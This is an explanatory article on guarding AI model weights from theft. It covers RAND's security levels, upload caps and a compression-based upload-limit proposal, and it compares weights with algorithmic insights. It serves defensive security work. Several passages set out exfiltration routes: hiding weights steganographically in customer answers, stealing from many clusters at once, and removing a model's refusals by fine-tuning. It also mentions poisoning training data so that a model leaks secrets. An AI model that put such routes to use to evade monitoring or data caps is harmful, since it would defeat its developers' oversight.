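# Protecting AI model weights from theft, and why their size makes them easier to guard than algorithms

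## Model weights, the people who might steal them, and the five security levels

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training and uses to turn a prompt into an answer. Before training, the model has an architecture, which sets the order of its calculations, but its weights do nothing useful. A training program runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the answers. The developer then saves the weights as files. Running the trained model is called inference, and anyone with the files and enough computing power can do it, even without the developer's consent.

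Developers that sell access to their models have to keep the weights secret. Most valuable secrets are small, like a password or the recipe for a drug, but the weights of a leading model can fill a terabyte or more. Some security researchers think their size makes them easier to protect.

### How big the files are and where copies sit

Each learned number is a parameter. The size of the file depends on how many parameters the model has and how many bits (binary digits) the developer spends on each:

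file size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 500 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 1 trillion bytes, or 1 terabyte. Quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, shrinks the file but somewhat reduces the model's quality. The same model takes up 500 gigabytes at 8 bits and 250 at 4. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published the weights of its V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters and would take up about 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits.

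Companies that keep their weights secret usually keep the sizes secret too, so figures for the most valuable models are estimates. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND put frontier models (those that match or beat the most capable of their time) in the terabytes, based on an estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 from a podcast interview. Smaller models can be worth guarding too, and the sizes of one company's models may well span a factor of ten. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed using the size of weights as a defence in *Preventing exfiltration via upload limits seems promising* (2024). In a later note to the post, he guessed, with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had only about 100 billion parameters, because it produced text so fast. That would be 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

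The file also exists in more than one place. RAND's team considered five environments that need protection:

- the cluster of machines that trains the model
- the machines on which researchers modify and study it
- the servers that run it for the company's own staff
- the servers that answer paying customers over the internet
- the premises of any outside organisation that runs its own copy

Backups need protection too, because a thief can take the weights from a spare copy on a badly defended machine, however well the other copies are guarded. RAND counts such copies as an attack vector, meaning a distinct way of getting closer to the weights. Sharing weights with even one partner creates a similar risk, since their safety then depends on two companies' security. In October 2023, OpenAI stated that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased and proprietary models beyond itself and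 Microsoft, as VentureBeat reported in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

### What a thief gains and still needs

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids nearly everything that made it expensive to develop. Published figures for training costs are patchy. For models of 2023, RAND cites $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), notes that DeepSeek reported $5.6 million for V3, but that covers only the final training run, not the research and trial runs before it. Analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The cost of the final run therefore understates what a thief saves, since the weights also embody what the developer learned from earlier attempts. The 2023 figures are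 also a weak guide to what a leading model costs now, because the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year.

A thief can also use the model without supervision, as Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on weights, explained in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. A developer can watch how customers use a model through its servers, but not what happens on somebody else's machines. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can remove those refusals with a little further training.

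How long stolen weights stay valuable depends on what the thief wants. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, two years after a theft, an honest competitor could match the stolen model with an eighth of the original computing power. The weights therefore lose value quickly for a company or country trying to keep up commercially, though Nevo thinks a theft could still bring years of advantage. His main worry is misuse. A stolen model that can help someone do something terrible remains just as dangerous when a better model comes out a few months later.

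Besides the file, a thief needs a few other things, including chips to run the model. In 2024 RAND put the computing cost of inference below half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which is trivial next to the cost of training. That figure somewhat understates the difficulty for a small-time thief, because a model normally has to fit in the memory of its chips to run at a useful speed. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them just to load. This would deter a hobbyist but hardly trouble a state or a large firm, and a hobbyist can pass the file on to someone better equipped.

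To use the weights, the thief must also know the model's architecture, which defines the calculation they are used in. RAND's team thought an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, though Nevo cautioned that this does not always fully work. But the architecture contains far less information than the weights, many more employees need to know it, and RAND considers it harder to protect. Anyone capable of stealing the weights could probably get the architecture as well.

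None of this applies to models like DeepSeek-V3, whose weights anyone can download. Guarding a particular copy of such weights achieves nothing, and RAND leaves these models out. The security problem arises only when a developer decides to keep a model's weights private. Whether developers should publish their weights is a separate dispute.

### Why encryption is only part of the answer

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read them. Weights need it in storage, in transit and in use. Encrypting them in storage protects them if somebody steals or copies the disk, and encrypting them in transit protects them from wiretaps as they travel between machines. The first two are routine for any company with valuable data.

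Weights are hardest to protect while the model is in use. Inference consists largely of multiplying numbers that represent the prompt by the weights, and the machine repeats this for every token of the answer. An ordinary processor cannot do that arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so the server must first decrypt the weights into its working memory. An intruder who controls the server at that moment can read them there, however good the encryption on the disk. Since a commercial model answers customers around the clock, readable weights are in memory somewhere almost all the time.

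Confidential computing narrows this gap. The program runs in a sealed part of the processor, which decrypts the data inside and keeps them encrypted to everyone outside, including the machine's administrators. Experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but in mid-2024 RAND judged the technology not yet ready for production. The weights are also still readable inside the chip, so the defender now has to trust the chip's design and the company that made it.

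### Five grades of attacker, five levels of security

Calling model weights "secure" means little without specifying the attacker, so RAND uses two matching scales. Operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) grades attacks by the people, time and money behind them. Security levels (SL1 to SL5) grade defences by the attacks they should stop. In the table, the resources come from the definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce, and several of the examples come from Nevo's interview with Rodriguez and Harris.

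| Attacker grade | What one operation has behind it | Example | Matching security level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | One person with some professional skill spends several days and up to $1,000. | A teenager who runs hacking scripts from the internet | SL1 likely stops amateur attempts. |
| OC2 | One broadly capable hacker spends several weeks and up to $10,000, using tools already to hand. | A professional criminal who tries many companies in search of an easy one | SL2 likely stops most opportunistic efforts by professionals. |
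| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals spend several months and up to $1 million, or an insider uses existing access. | A ransomware gang, or a disgruntled researcher at the AI company | SL3 likely stops crime syndicates and insiders. |
| OC4 | A hundred specialists spend a year and up to $10 million, with a state's legal cover and its power to intercept communications. | A state-sponsored group that steals commercial secrets | SL4 likely stops most standard operations by the leading cyber powers. |
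| OC5 | A thousand people with skills years ahead of public knowledge spend years and up to $1 billion. | One of the few operations that a top intelligence service ranks above all others | SL5's builders could plausibly claim to stop most such operations. |

The scale grades operations rather than attackers, so the same attacker can appear at more than one grade. The most capable states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year and reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. Whether a model is safe from China or Russia therefore depends on how badly that state wants the file, and no single grade on the scale captures it. An OC5 operation can have ten times the people and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation.

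OC3 is a slightly awkward category because it combines outside gangs, which have skill but no access, with employees, who may have access but little skill. RAND groups them because defending against either costs about the same, though the defences only partly overlap. A company that defends well against gangs but could still lose its weights to an employee has not reached SL3.

A system that is "likely" to stop an operation, as the definitions put it, may still fail against repeated attempts, which states have the resources to make. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has a 90% chance of stopping any single operation. If ten independent operations target it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

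The wording for SL5 is deliberately weaker still. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers, and that the missing measures might take around five years to develop. The scale has stayed in use, and a taskforce has taken on writing a standard for the top level, as the Institute for Security and Technology describes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

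### Algorithmic insights, and the claim about size

A rival might want to steal two things from an AI company, its model weights and its know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems, for instance by making them cheaper or more capable. A small insight might be a new way of laying out a prompt, which an employee could explain in a few sentences. A large one might be a complete custom system for training models, which takes tens of thousands of lines of code. At 40 characters a line, 50,000 lines come to 2 megabytes, and a one-terabyte file of weights is 500,000 times as big.

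Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately. A stolen insight has to be built into a new model first, which takes chips, data and engineers, but the thief can then apply it to every model they train. The two assets overlap somewhat, since weights can reveal part of the technique that produced them. RAND's 2026 study grades the protection of insights on a parallel scale, the insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), against the same five grades of attacker.

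RAND's 2024 report states as a technical assumption, in its scope chapter, that frontier models are large and will probably grow, "making their unauthorized duplication or theft easier to monitor or prevent". Greenblatt had already published a fuller version of this idea that February, built around an output-rate limit, which is a cap on how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights. He has since called the strategy somewhat less compelling because some newer models seem to be smaller.

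The large size of model weights mainly makes them harder to steal over the internet. Stolen weights must leave a data centre either through its internet connection or physically, which the online post *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* describes as "a hard drive going out the front door". A terabyte is a lot to send unnoticed through a restricted connection, but it fits on a pocket-sized drive.

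Size is only one reason to expect weights to be easier to guard than insights. RAND's team pointed out that most people who use a model never need to read the weights file, so a company can put the weights behind software that returns answers but not copies of the weights. That would work for a 10-gigabyte file too. Evidence that companies can protect weights therefore doesn't necessarily show that size protects them.

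The evidence for and against the claim comes from several sources. Calculations show how long it would take to transfer a file of a given size out of a network under a given limit on outgoing data. Expert judgement and published engineering specifications indicate what a determined company could build. Researchers have run experiments on compressing weights, detecting their removal, and carrying out attacks that never touch the stored file. There is also evidence from recorded thefts and from AI companies' actual practices.

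## How file size limits theft: the calculation

A thief who has broken into a machine that holds a model's weights still has to get them out. Over a network, the time this takes is a simple division:

theft time = bytes the thief needs ÷ bytes per day that can leave unnoticed

The top half is the file-size formula with two changes in the thief's favour:

bytes needed = parameters × bits kept per parameter ÷ 8 × fraction of the model needed

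A thief can quantize the weights before sending them, and may be able to do without part of the model. Quantizing a one-terabyte model from 16 bits per weight to 4 reduces it to 250 gigabytes. Stealing that copy takes 250 days if 1 gigabyte a day can leave unnoticed, or 2.5 days if 100 gigabytes a day can.

The formula applies only to theft over the network, not to someone carrying out a disk by hand. Defenders using it also need to decide how long a theft must take for the weights to be adequately protected. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) distinguish three speeds of theft in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. A very fast theft is over before anyone can react, for instance if 10,000 hacked servers each send out one ten-thousandth of the file. A theft that takes days or weeks gives the security team a chance to find and stop it. One that takes months or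 years may deliver a model that is no longer worth much, at least to a commercial thief.

### RAND's caps on a one-terabyte model

One option RAND gave for SL3 in 2024 lets approved researchers run any code on a server that holds the weights, provided that the server's total output stays under a cap. RAND's example cap is 400 kilobytes an hour, which is 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35% of a one-terabyte file. RAND describes this rate as about 100 bits per second, but it is 111 bytes per second, so "bits" appears to be a mistake.

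RAND advises developers not to assume that a thief needs the whole file. Copies at 4 bits per weight still work decently. Many large models also have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some parts of the model for any given token, and RAND thinks that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Since thieves may find other ways to shrink the file, RAND recommends planning as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size, and preferably smaller still. Assuming less than a tenth seems right, because a quarter of a 4-bit copy is already a sixteenth the size of a 16-bit original.

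The table gives the resulting theft times for a model that fills 1 terabyte at 16 bits, assuming that the thief can use the entire allowance.

| What the thief takes | Size | One server at 400 KB an hour | 50 researchers with 1 GB a month each | SL4 cap of 5% of the file a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The full file | 1,000 GB | 285 years | 20 months | 20 years |
| A 4-bit copy | 250 GB | 71 years | 5 months | 5 years |
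| RAND's tenfold margin | 100 GB | 28.5 years | 2 months | 2 years |
| A quarter of a 4-bit copy | 62.5 GB | 18 years | 5 to 6 weeks | 15 months |

The column for researchers shows the weak point. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte to use as they wish, with a hard limit on the number of accounts, for example 50. One dishonest researcher would need more than eight years to remove 100 gigabytes, but all 50 accounts together could do it in two months. Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but an outsider who took over the system that manages their accounts could use all of them. The quotas could also exceed the limit RAND suggests in the same passage, a rule of thumb that total output should stay below 1% of the weights a year. For this model the limit is 10 gigabytes, which 50 researchers using their full quotas would reach in six days.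 A company that adopts quotas would therefore also need to cap the total.

At SL3, these caps apply only to researchers who run their own code. Customers can reach the model through software that accepts and returns text, with no limit on total output. At SL4, RAND wants hardware, such as cables with limited bandwidth, to hold the total output of all connections each year to a small share of the weights' size. It gives 5% as an example but says the threshold needs more research. At 5%, a thief would need two years to remove 100 gigabytes in the case of the one-terabyte model.

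SL5 allows up to 50 gigabytes a month to leave a fully isolated network, so 100 gigabytes would again take two months. But several people have to review and approve every transfer, and each device used to carry data out can hold at most a hundredth of the weights. A thief would have to get many such devices past the reviewers.

A percentage cap like the one at SL4 gives the same theft time for a model of any size. At 5% a year, stealing a tenth of the file always takes two years. But a larger model can send out more answers under the same cap. Five per cent of a 100-terabyte model is 5 terabytes of answers a year, while 5% of a 200-gigabyte model is only 10 gigabytes. Size therefore helps because a company with a larger model can more easily operate under a cap low enough to slow theft.

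### How much can leave inside ordinary answers

Without a tight cap, customers' answers are a wide channel. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model a thief who controls the servers and hides pieces of the weights in answers to accounts that he has set up himself. This kind of hiding is called steganography. Their formula, rearranged slightly, is:

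days = model size × compression ratio ÷ (data sent per user per day × number of fake users × fraction that can carry hidden data)

They assume a service with 100 million daily users, of whom 200,000 could be fake without attracting attention. Published methods can hide up to 5 bits in an English word, which takes up about 40 bits as plain text, so they let a tenth of the traffic carry stolen data. The model is their guess at GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters. A 4-bit copy of it would be 900 gigabytes, and their traffic figures then give these times:

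| What an average user receives per day | Data per user | Time to remove a 4-bit copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 pages of text | 30 KB | 1,500 days |
| The same, plus one image | 1.5 MB | 29 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 30 MB | 36 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 1.2 GB | 56 minutes |

Brown and colleagues assume that a thief could shrink the weights to a thirty-second of their size, which would divide all these times by eight. They also assume that the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft each day. The thief would then have a 22% chance of staying hidden for 1,500 days and a 97% chance of staying hidden for 29 days. The detection rate is a guess, and because it doesn't rise with the amount of data moved each day, it understates the chance of noticing a fast theft.

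The type of output affects the speed of theft far more than any plausible difference in model size. A single image a day makes the theft about 50 times faster. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from the systems that turn its output into pictures or speech. The machines holding the weights then send out only the language model's own output, and the company can set their upload limit to match. The researchers call strict upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences.

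### Greenblatt's proposal

Ryan Greenblatt's version of the idea aims to prevent theft rather than just slow it down. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, he asks whether a company could serve all its customers while sending out less data in total than the weights contain. If so, even an attacker with complete control of the servers could not get the weights out over the network. He gives about a 25% chance that this would work fairly cheaply, and about a 60% chance that compressing answers and restricting uploads would at least be a useful line of defence. He also warns that he is not a security expert.

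Greenblatt starts from how companies divide their computing power. If a model will process vastly more text for customers than it was trained on, the company would probably do better to put more computing power into training a better model. So he expects the most powerful model to process at most 10 or 100 times as many tokens over its lifetime as it was trained on, and perhaps far fewer than it was trained on. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, a finding by DeepMind researchers, training uses computing power most efficiently with about 20 tokens per parameter. Many of the tokens that a model handles are prompts, which don't have to leave the building. Greenblatt concludes that the number of tokens a model writes might be similar to its number of parameters.

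That last step is imprecise. A model that generated as many tokens as it was trained on would produce 20 per parameter, and one that generated a hundred times as many would produce 2,000. Greenblatt calls the ratio the main uncertainty in his proposal, and he more cautiously predicts that outgoing data will exceed the weights in size by at most a few orders of magnitude.

Compression is supposed to close the gap. The company splits its service into an inner data centre, which has the valuable weights, and an outer one, which deals with customers. Both have a copy of a weaker model that nobody would much mind losing. An answer then travels as follows:

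1. The outer data centre passes the customer's prompt inward, with an ID number and a seed for any random choices.
2. The strong model in the inner data centre writes the answer.
3. The inner data centre compresses the answer, using the weaker model's predictions of each next token, and sends out the result with the ID.
4. The outer data centre uses its own copy of the weaker model to reverse the compression, and sends the customer the full text.

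The compression method, arithmetic coding, uses about −log₂(p) bits for a token to which the weaker model gave probability p. A token given a probability of 50% takes 1 bit, and one given 93% takes about 0.1. Uncompressed English text takes about 36 bits per token, assuming 6 bytes per word, including the space, and four tokens for every three words.

Greenblatt's optimistic figure is 0.1 bits per token. In a small experiment for the proposal, Fabien Roger trained a small language model to imitate a bigger one and measured how well it predicted the bigger one's answers. He got below 1 bit per token, and larger pairs of models did better, but 0.1 looked out of reach without further measures, such as training the strong model to write more predictably. The bigger model in this test always chose its most likely next word, which made its answers easier to predict than those of many real services.

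Greenblatt also suggests sending out less data. If a model writes several drafts and picks the best, the rejected drafts can stay inside the data centre. Its private reasoning can stay there too, unless a monitoring system flags it for review. Researchers who use the model heavily could work in an intermediate data centre next door, with its own limits on what leaves it.

He then illustrated the scale with an imagined GPT-6. He took GPT-4 to be about 1 terabyte after compression and assumed that each generation would have ten times as many parameters, which puts GPT-6 at 100 terabytes. If GPT-6 wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on Earth, it would produce 800 trillion tokens. At 0.1 bits each, they would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights.

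### Why a cap can hold when the servers do not

Most defences depend on complicated software, and an attacker who knows enough flaws that the defenders haven't found can get through much of it. A data cap only requires a device that counts the data passing through a cable and cuts the connection at a limit. The device doesn't need to distinguish the model's answers from stolen weights, and it works even if an attacker controls every server, because the data still have to pass through it.

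Because the task is so simple, a company can do it several times. Greenblatt proposes splitting the light in the fibre-optic cable between independent monitors, some of them built from chips made by an unusual process, in case ordinary chips contain a backdoor. The monitors need only a display for staff to watch, with no internet connection. The cable should be too slow to carry the full weights in a reasonable time, in case all the monitors fail. The company would also have to control signals that bypass the count, such as messages hidden in the timing of packets.

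An attacker probably couldn't use the whole allowance. They would need to generate huge amounts of fake customer traffic or tamper with real answers, and customers may notice if their answers get worse. So even an allowance somewhat larger than the weights should help.

This is the most convincing part of the argument, and it does not depend on Greenblatt's traffic forecasts. Those forecasts matter for judging whether a company could set the cap low enough.

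### What the published token counts imply

DeepSeek provides the best test, because the size of its models is public and it has counted input and output tokens separately. Its V3 and R1 models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens over 24 hours in February 2025, according to company figures republished by the hosting firm Atlas Cloud. The two models are the same size and have 1.34 trillion parameters in total. At that rate, they would generate one token per parameter in eight days and about 46 per parameter in a year. The yearly figure is within Greenblatt's few orders of magnitude but far from one token per parameter.

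The time needed to send out a copy of the weights depends on how much the service's answers are compressed. As plain text, DeepSeek's answers came to some 750 gigabytes a day, more than the 671 gigabytes of a 4-bit copy of both models. At 1 bit per token, roughly what Roger achieved, the service would take 32 days to send out 671 gigabytes. At the 0.1 bits Greenblatt hoped for, it would take about 320 days. A thief who could hijack only a tenth of the traffic would need ten times as long, almost a year at 1 bit per token and almost nine years at 0.1. These delays are a real obstacle, but for a whole service they fall short of the guarantee Greenblatt wanted.

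The large American companies publish bigger numbers that are harder to interpret. OpenAI reported on 31 March 2026 that its application programming interfaces (APIs), through which customers' software uses its models, processed more than 15 billion tokens per minute. The figure was 6 billion in October 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption*. Google said in its *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) that its models processed over 16 billion tokens per minute for API customers, up from 10 billion a quarter earlier. Across all its products, Google was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month by May, according to Business Today's *The AI War* (2026).

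These counts cover many models and don't separate input tokens from output tokens. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, which covers an earlier total, argues that such figures mostly reflect computing effort and are a poor measure of real usage. The counts therefore overstate the traffic that a cap would have to allow, perhaps by a lot.

Even so, they allow a rough check of the GPT-6 example. If output makes up the same share of OpenAI's API traffic as it did of DeepSeek's, about 22%, then OpenAI's models write around 850 trillion tokens for API customers in six months. That is slightly more than the book for every person on Earth that Greenblatt chose as an obviously massive amount. At 0.1 bits per token, it is nearly 11 terabytes. His scheme would still work for a single 100-terabyte model, but a one-terabyte model with the same traffic would produce answers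 totaling more than ten times the size of its weights. His guess about traffic has held up well, so whether the scheme works now depends on the size of the most valuable models, which the companies keep secret.

A cap on a single cluster of machines is more practical, because each cluster handles only part of the traffic. DeepSeek used 227 eight-chip servers on average. Twelve of them, carrying an average load, would send out about 400 gigabytes a year at 1 bit per token, so a thief who took every bit would need ten months to get a 4-bit copy of V3. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a higher speed in a benchmark on 12 such servers, 22,300 output tokens per second per server. If all 12 ran at that speed continuously, the theft would take about four months.

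RAND's SL4 figure is hard to reconcile with this. A yearly cap of 5 per cent of the model's size would be 67 gigabytes for V3 at 16 bits. At average load and 1 bit per token, the 12 servers would produce six times that much. They would stay under the cap only at close to 0.1 bits per token. A company that wanted to sell access on a large scale would need a looser cap or much better compression than Roger's.

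An attacker may also get around separate caps by stealing from several clusters at once. Clusters that serve the same model hold identical weights and usually run the same software, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one may get into all of them and take a different piece of the weights from each. The attacker's total rate is then the sum of the caps. At 1 bit per token across DeepSeek's whole service, the time to steal a 4-bit copy of V3 falls to 16 days.

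### The dispute over caps and normal service

The experts RAND consulted had a "heated debate" about limits on output, which RAND does not settle. Some thought the limits would be incredibly useful and barely affect legitimate use. Others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. Judging by the arithmetic, both sides could be right about different uses. A few dozen researchers can probably manage with a gigabyte of output a month, but a popular commercial service cannot run on a yearly output of 5% of the weights' size without extraordinary compression.

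Among other objections, commenters on Greenblatt's post said that a thief could spread the theft over many customer sessions. At 128 bytes per session and 10 million sessions a month, a 640-gigabyte model would take about 40 years to leak, but at a billion sessions a month it would take only five months. The reply was that only total outflow matters. A cap on the total stops a thousand small leaks as well as one large one, although a service with a hundred times as many customers will need a higher cap.

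Smaller models are a more serious problem, and they are the reason Greenblatt became less enthusiastic. RAND also warned that limits on output might become unworkable if much smaller models acquired dangerous capabilities. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up only 50 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, and traffic like DeepSeek's, at 1 bit per token, would carry that much in under two and a half days. Reasoning models give developers another reason to keep models small, since a model that writes thousands of words before answering is cheaper to run if it is small. Greenblatt replies that customers usually don't need to see the reasoning, so it doesn't have to be sent out. He thinks the computing power spent per visible word has probably gone up since GPT-4, even if the models have shrunk. A later reviewer of the post argued that the shrinkage was a one-off and expected models to start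 growing again in 2026.

Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reported in September that token use had grown more than 25-fold in a year and doubled in the previous month. Greenblatt assumed that traffic and model size would each grow tenfold per generation, but it seems unlikely that model sizes have grown as fast as this traffic.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, make the accounting harder. An agent's private notes can stay inside the capped area, but its commands and any code or files it writes must reach the machine it is working on. A company could move the tools inside the capped area too. Greenblatt concedes that keeping intermediate results inside adds a good deal of complexity, because later steps may need to refer to them.

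A company's own staff may be the heaviest users. Commenters pointed out that an engineer might run thousands of automated tests and want all the output on an ordinary workstation. Sam Altman said in Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) that the company's top internal user goes through about 100 billion tokens a month. If 1% of those left the capped area as plain text, they would come to 4.5 gigabytes, more than four times RAND's monthly quota. Greenblatt suggests that staff analyse the output in the data centre next door, without taking it away. That seems workable, though a thief could then try to move the weights there first. RAND adds that much of the popular software for debugging models and studying how they work inside currently requires full access to the weights, so researchers would have to change their tools too.

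Any company with several data centres also has to move weights between them, and sending a one-terabyte file through a link capped at 50 gigabytes a year would take 20 years. The company therefore needs a way around its own cap, which a thief could exploit if it were left unprotected. RAND would have several people, including a senior executive, approve each such copy and fix the number of copies in advance. Greenblatt suggests physically carrying the weights to the new site under guard.

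Finally, an attacker inside the data centre could run the model there, without supervision, instead of stealing the weights. He would need to send out only the answers he wants, which are tiny by comparison. Greenblatt considers this much less bad than losing the weights, because the company can still discover the intruder and shut him out, but accepts that it could cause huge problems. The attacker might also use the company's chips to train a smaller imitation of the model and steal that instead. This would tie up many chips for a long time, and Greenblatt doubts that anyone could hide it.

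## Why experts judge weights easier to protect than algorithms

A cap on outgoing data does little to protect a secret small enough to email. Under RAND's example cap for SL3, sending out a one-terabyte model would take 285 years, but sending out a 2-megabyte training program would take five hours. Many valuable techniques are much smaller than that, and employees remember them when they leave work. RAND's studies of weights and of insights both relied heavily on expert opinion.

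### How the two studies used experts

For its 2024 study of weights, RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight from security teams, and four had formerly worked at such companies. The rest were six government specialists in national security, six security experts from industry and two experts on insider threats. RAND compiled 38 attack vectors and looked for a real case of each. If it found none, it generally kept the vector only if most experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several knew of nonpublic cases.

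The team then scored each vector for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). A score roughly represents the chance that a single operation of that grade could carry out the attack against an average technology company with only SL1 security. The attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. Experts corrected draft scores and later debated them in workshops, but most commented on only a minority of the vectors, so the published scores are the team's estimate of the central expert opinion. The team also used the scores to set the security levels, generally assigning a defence to the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on the attack it addresses.

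Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the study of insights in July 2026. Ten of its 20 experts attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. The researchers also held eight 45-minute interviews. Their table of participants' expertise lists only one person for AI research, although the defences would disrupt AI researchers' work most.

Experts in this study answered yes or no on whether an attack was feasible and whether defences could reduce the risk. The researchers totalled the answers, converted them to a five-point scale, and compared attackers' apparent capabilities with the apparent strength of the defences to find security levels that were too weak or too strong. The scale therefore measures agreement rather than likelihood. If 18 of 20 experts call an attack feasible, it scores near the top, even if each thinks it would work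 only one time in ten. The report refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix covers a different subject and the scores are missing.

Methods like these can produce a thorough list of attacks and a rough ranking of them, but they are much less reliable for estimating probabilities, especially of attacks by states. The experts in the 2024 study largely agreed about weaker attackers but not about OC4 and OC5. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so estimates based on public cases probably understate what states can do.

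Neither study appears to have polled its experts on whether weights are easier to protect than algorithms. The 2024 report makes this claim in its chapter on scope, as a reason for focusing on weights. The 2026 workshop focused on what counts as an insight, who could steal one and which defences help. Sella Nevo and Henry Alexander Bradley worked on both studies, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

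The number of attack vectors, 44 for insights and 38 for weights, also doesn't settle whether weights are easier to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their list as the 38 older vectors plus six new ones, but only about 30 entries clearly appear in both lists. Password cracking, for example, no longer has its own entry, and seduction now has one. The totals depend partly on how finely each team divided up the attacks. The case for weights being easier to protect therefore rests on the reasons given for it, which outsiders can examine.

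### Four differences between weights and insights

The most obvious difference is size. A half-hour phone call at 150 words a minute carries about 27 kilobytes of text, which is enough to convey many algorithmic insights. Reading out a one-terabyte weight file would take 37 million such calls, and photographing it from a screen that shows 4 kilobytes at a time would take 250 million pictures.

Attacks that play only a supporting role in stealing weights, for instance by capturing a password, can therefore be enough to steal an insight. Five of the six vectors that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mark as new involve talking to people or watching them:

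- former employees who take their knowledge elsewhere
- conversations designed to draw out information
- surveillance from outside the building
- surveillance from inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder

The sixth is poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets. The study cites a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which hired testers tried to get sensitive information just by looking at screens and desks, and succeeded in 91% of attempts.

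Insights, like a model's architecture, also have to reach more people than the weights do, but how many people learn them depends partly on habit. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that thousands of people had access to the leading labs' most important secrets. He thought probably only dozens at any one lab needed the key details of a given breakthrough.

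Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or infeasible. If companies could limit both access to weights and knowledge of algorithms to a few dozen people each, the two would mostly stop differing in how many people could leak them. Even then, an insider would have to get a file out to steal weights, but could take an algorithmic idea to another company just by changing jobs.

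People can also use weights without reading them, but they usually have to understand a technique to apply it. There are partial exceptions. For example, a company could let researchers submit data to a training system without showing them its code. ISL3 includes a similar measure, in which software assembles the sensitive parts of a program only when a job runs and then removes or locks the result.

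Finally, weights can stay in a few places, while insights spread across laptops, chat messages, documents and people's memories.

A small file can have all these advantages except size. For example, the private keys that companies use to sign software are tiny, but they can be kept in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs with a key without releasing it. RAND recommends developing similar devices for AI models. Attackers have still obtained signing keys, including one of Microsoft's. Because a key is so small, one brief lapse is enough to lose it. A large file gives the defender more time to notice a lapse, so size is most useful as a backup when the other protections fail.

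### The rule that keeps weights off laptops

SL2, the level meant to stop opportunistic professionals, already requires companies to keep weights only on servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this removes whole categories of attack on employees' devices. A thief might take a researcher's laptop from a hotel room, copy its disk at an airport inspection or break into a home office, but won't get the weights if they were never on the laptop. The company therefore doesn't have to rely on the laptop's encryption to protect them.

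Insights have no equivalent rule, because researchers write code, draft papers and discuss results on those same devices. ISL2 instead requires disk encryption, software that can remotely wipe a lost phone or laptop, and careful disposal of documents. It also bans sending sensitive insights through personal email and requires a formal exit procedure for departing staff.

These measures help, but they have to work in many places at once. Suppose 500 devices hold valuable insights and each has an independent 0.2% chance of being compromised in a year. The chance that at least one is compromised that year is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%. Dividing the insights among teams reduces what a thief would find but doesn't eliminate the risk.

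A rule that the weights stay on the server doesn't fully protect them. A stolen laptop may hold a login that helps an attacker reach the server, and a thief needs only one forgotten copy stored elsewhere. But the weights' size probably makes the rule easier to follow. An ordinary laptop can't run a one-terabyte model, so employees have little reason to keep a copy on one.

### Why valuable ideas lack a "size defense"

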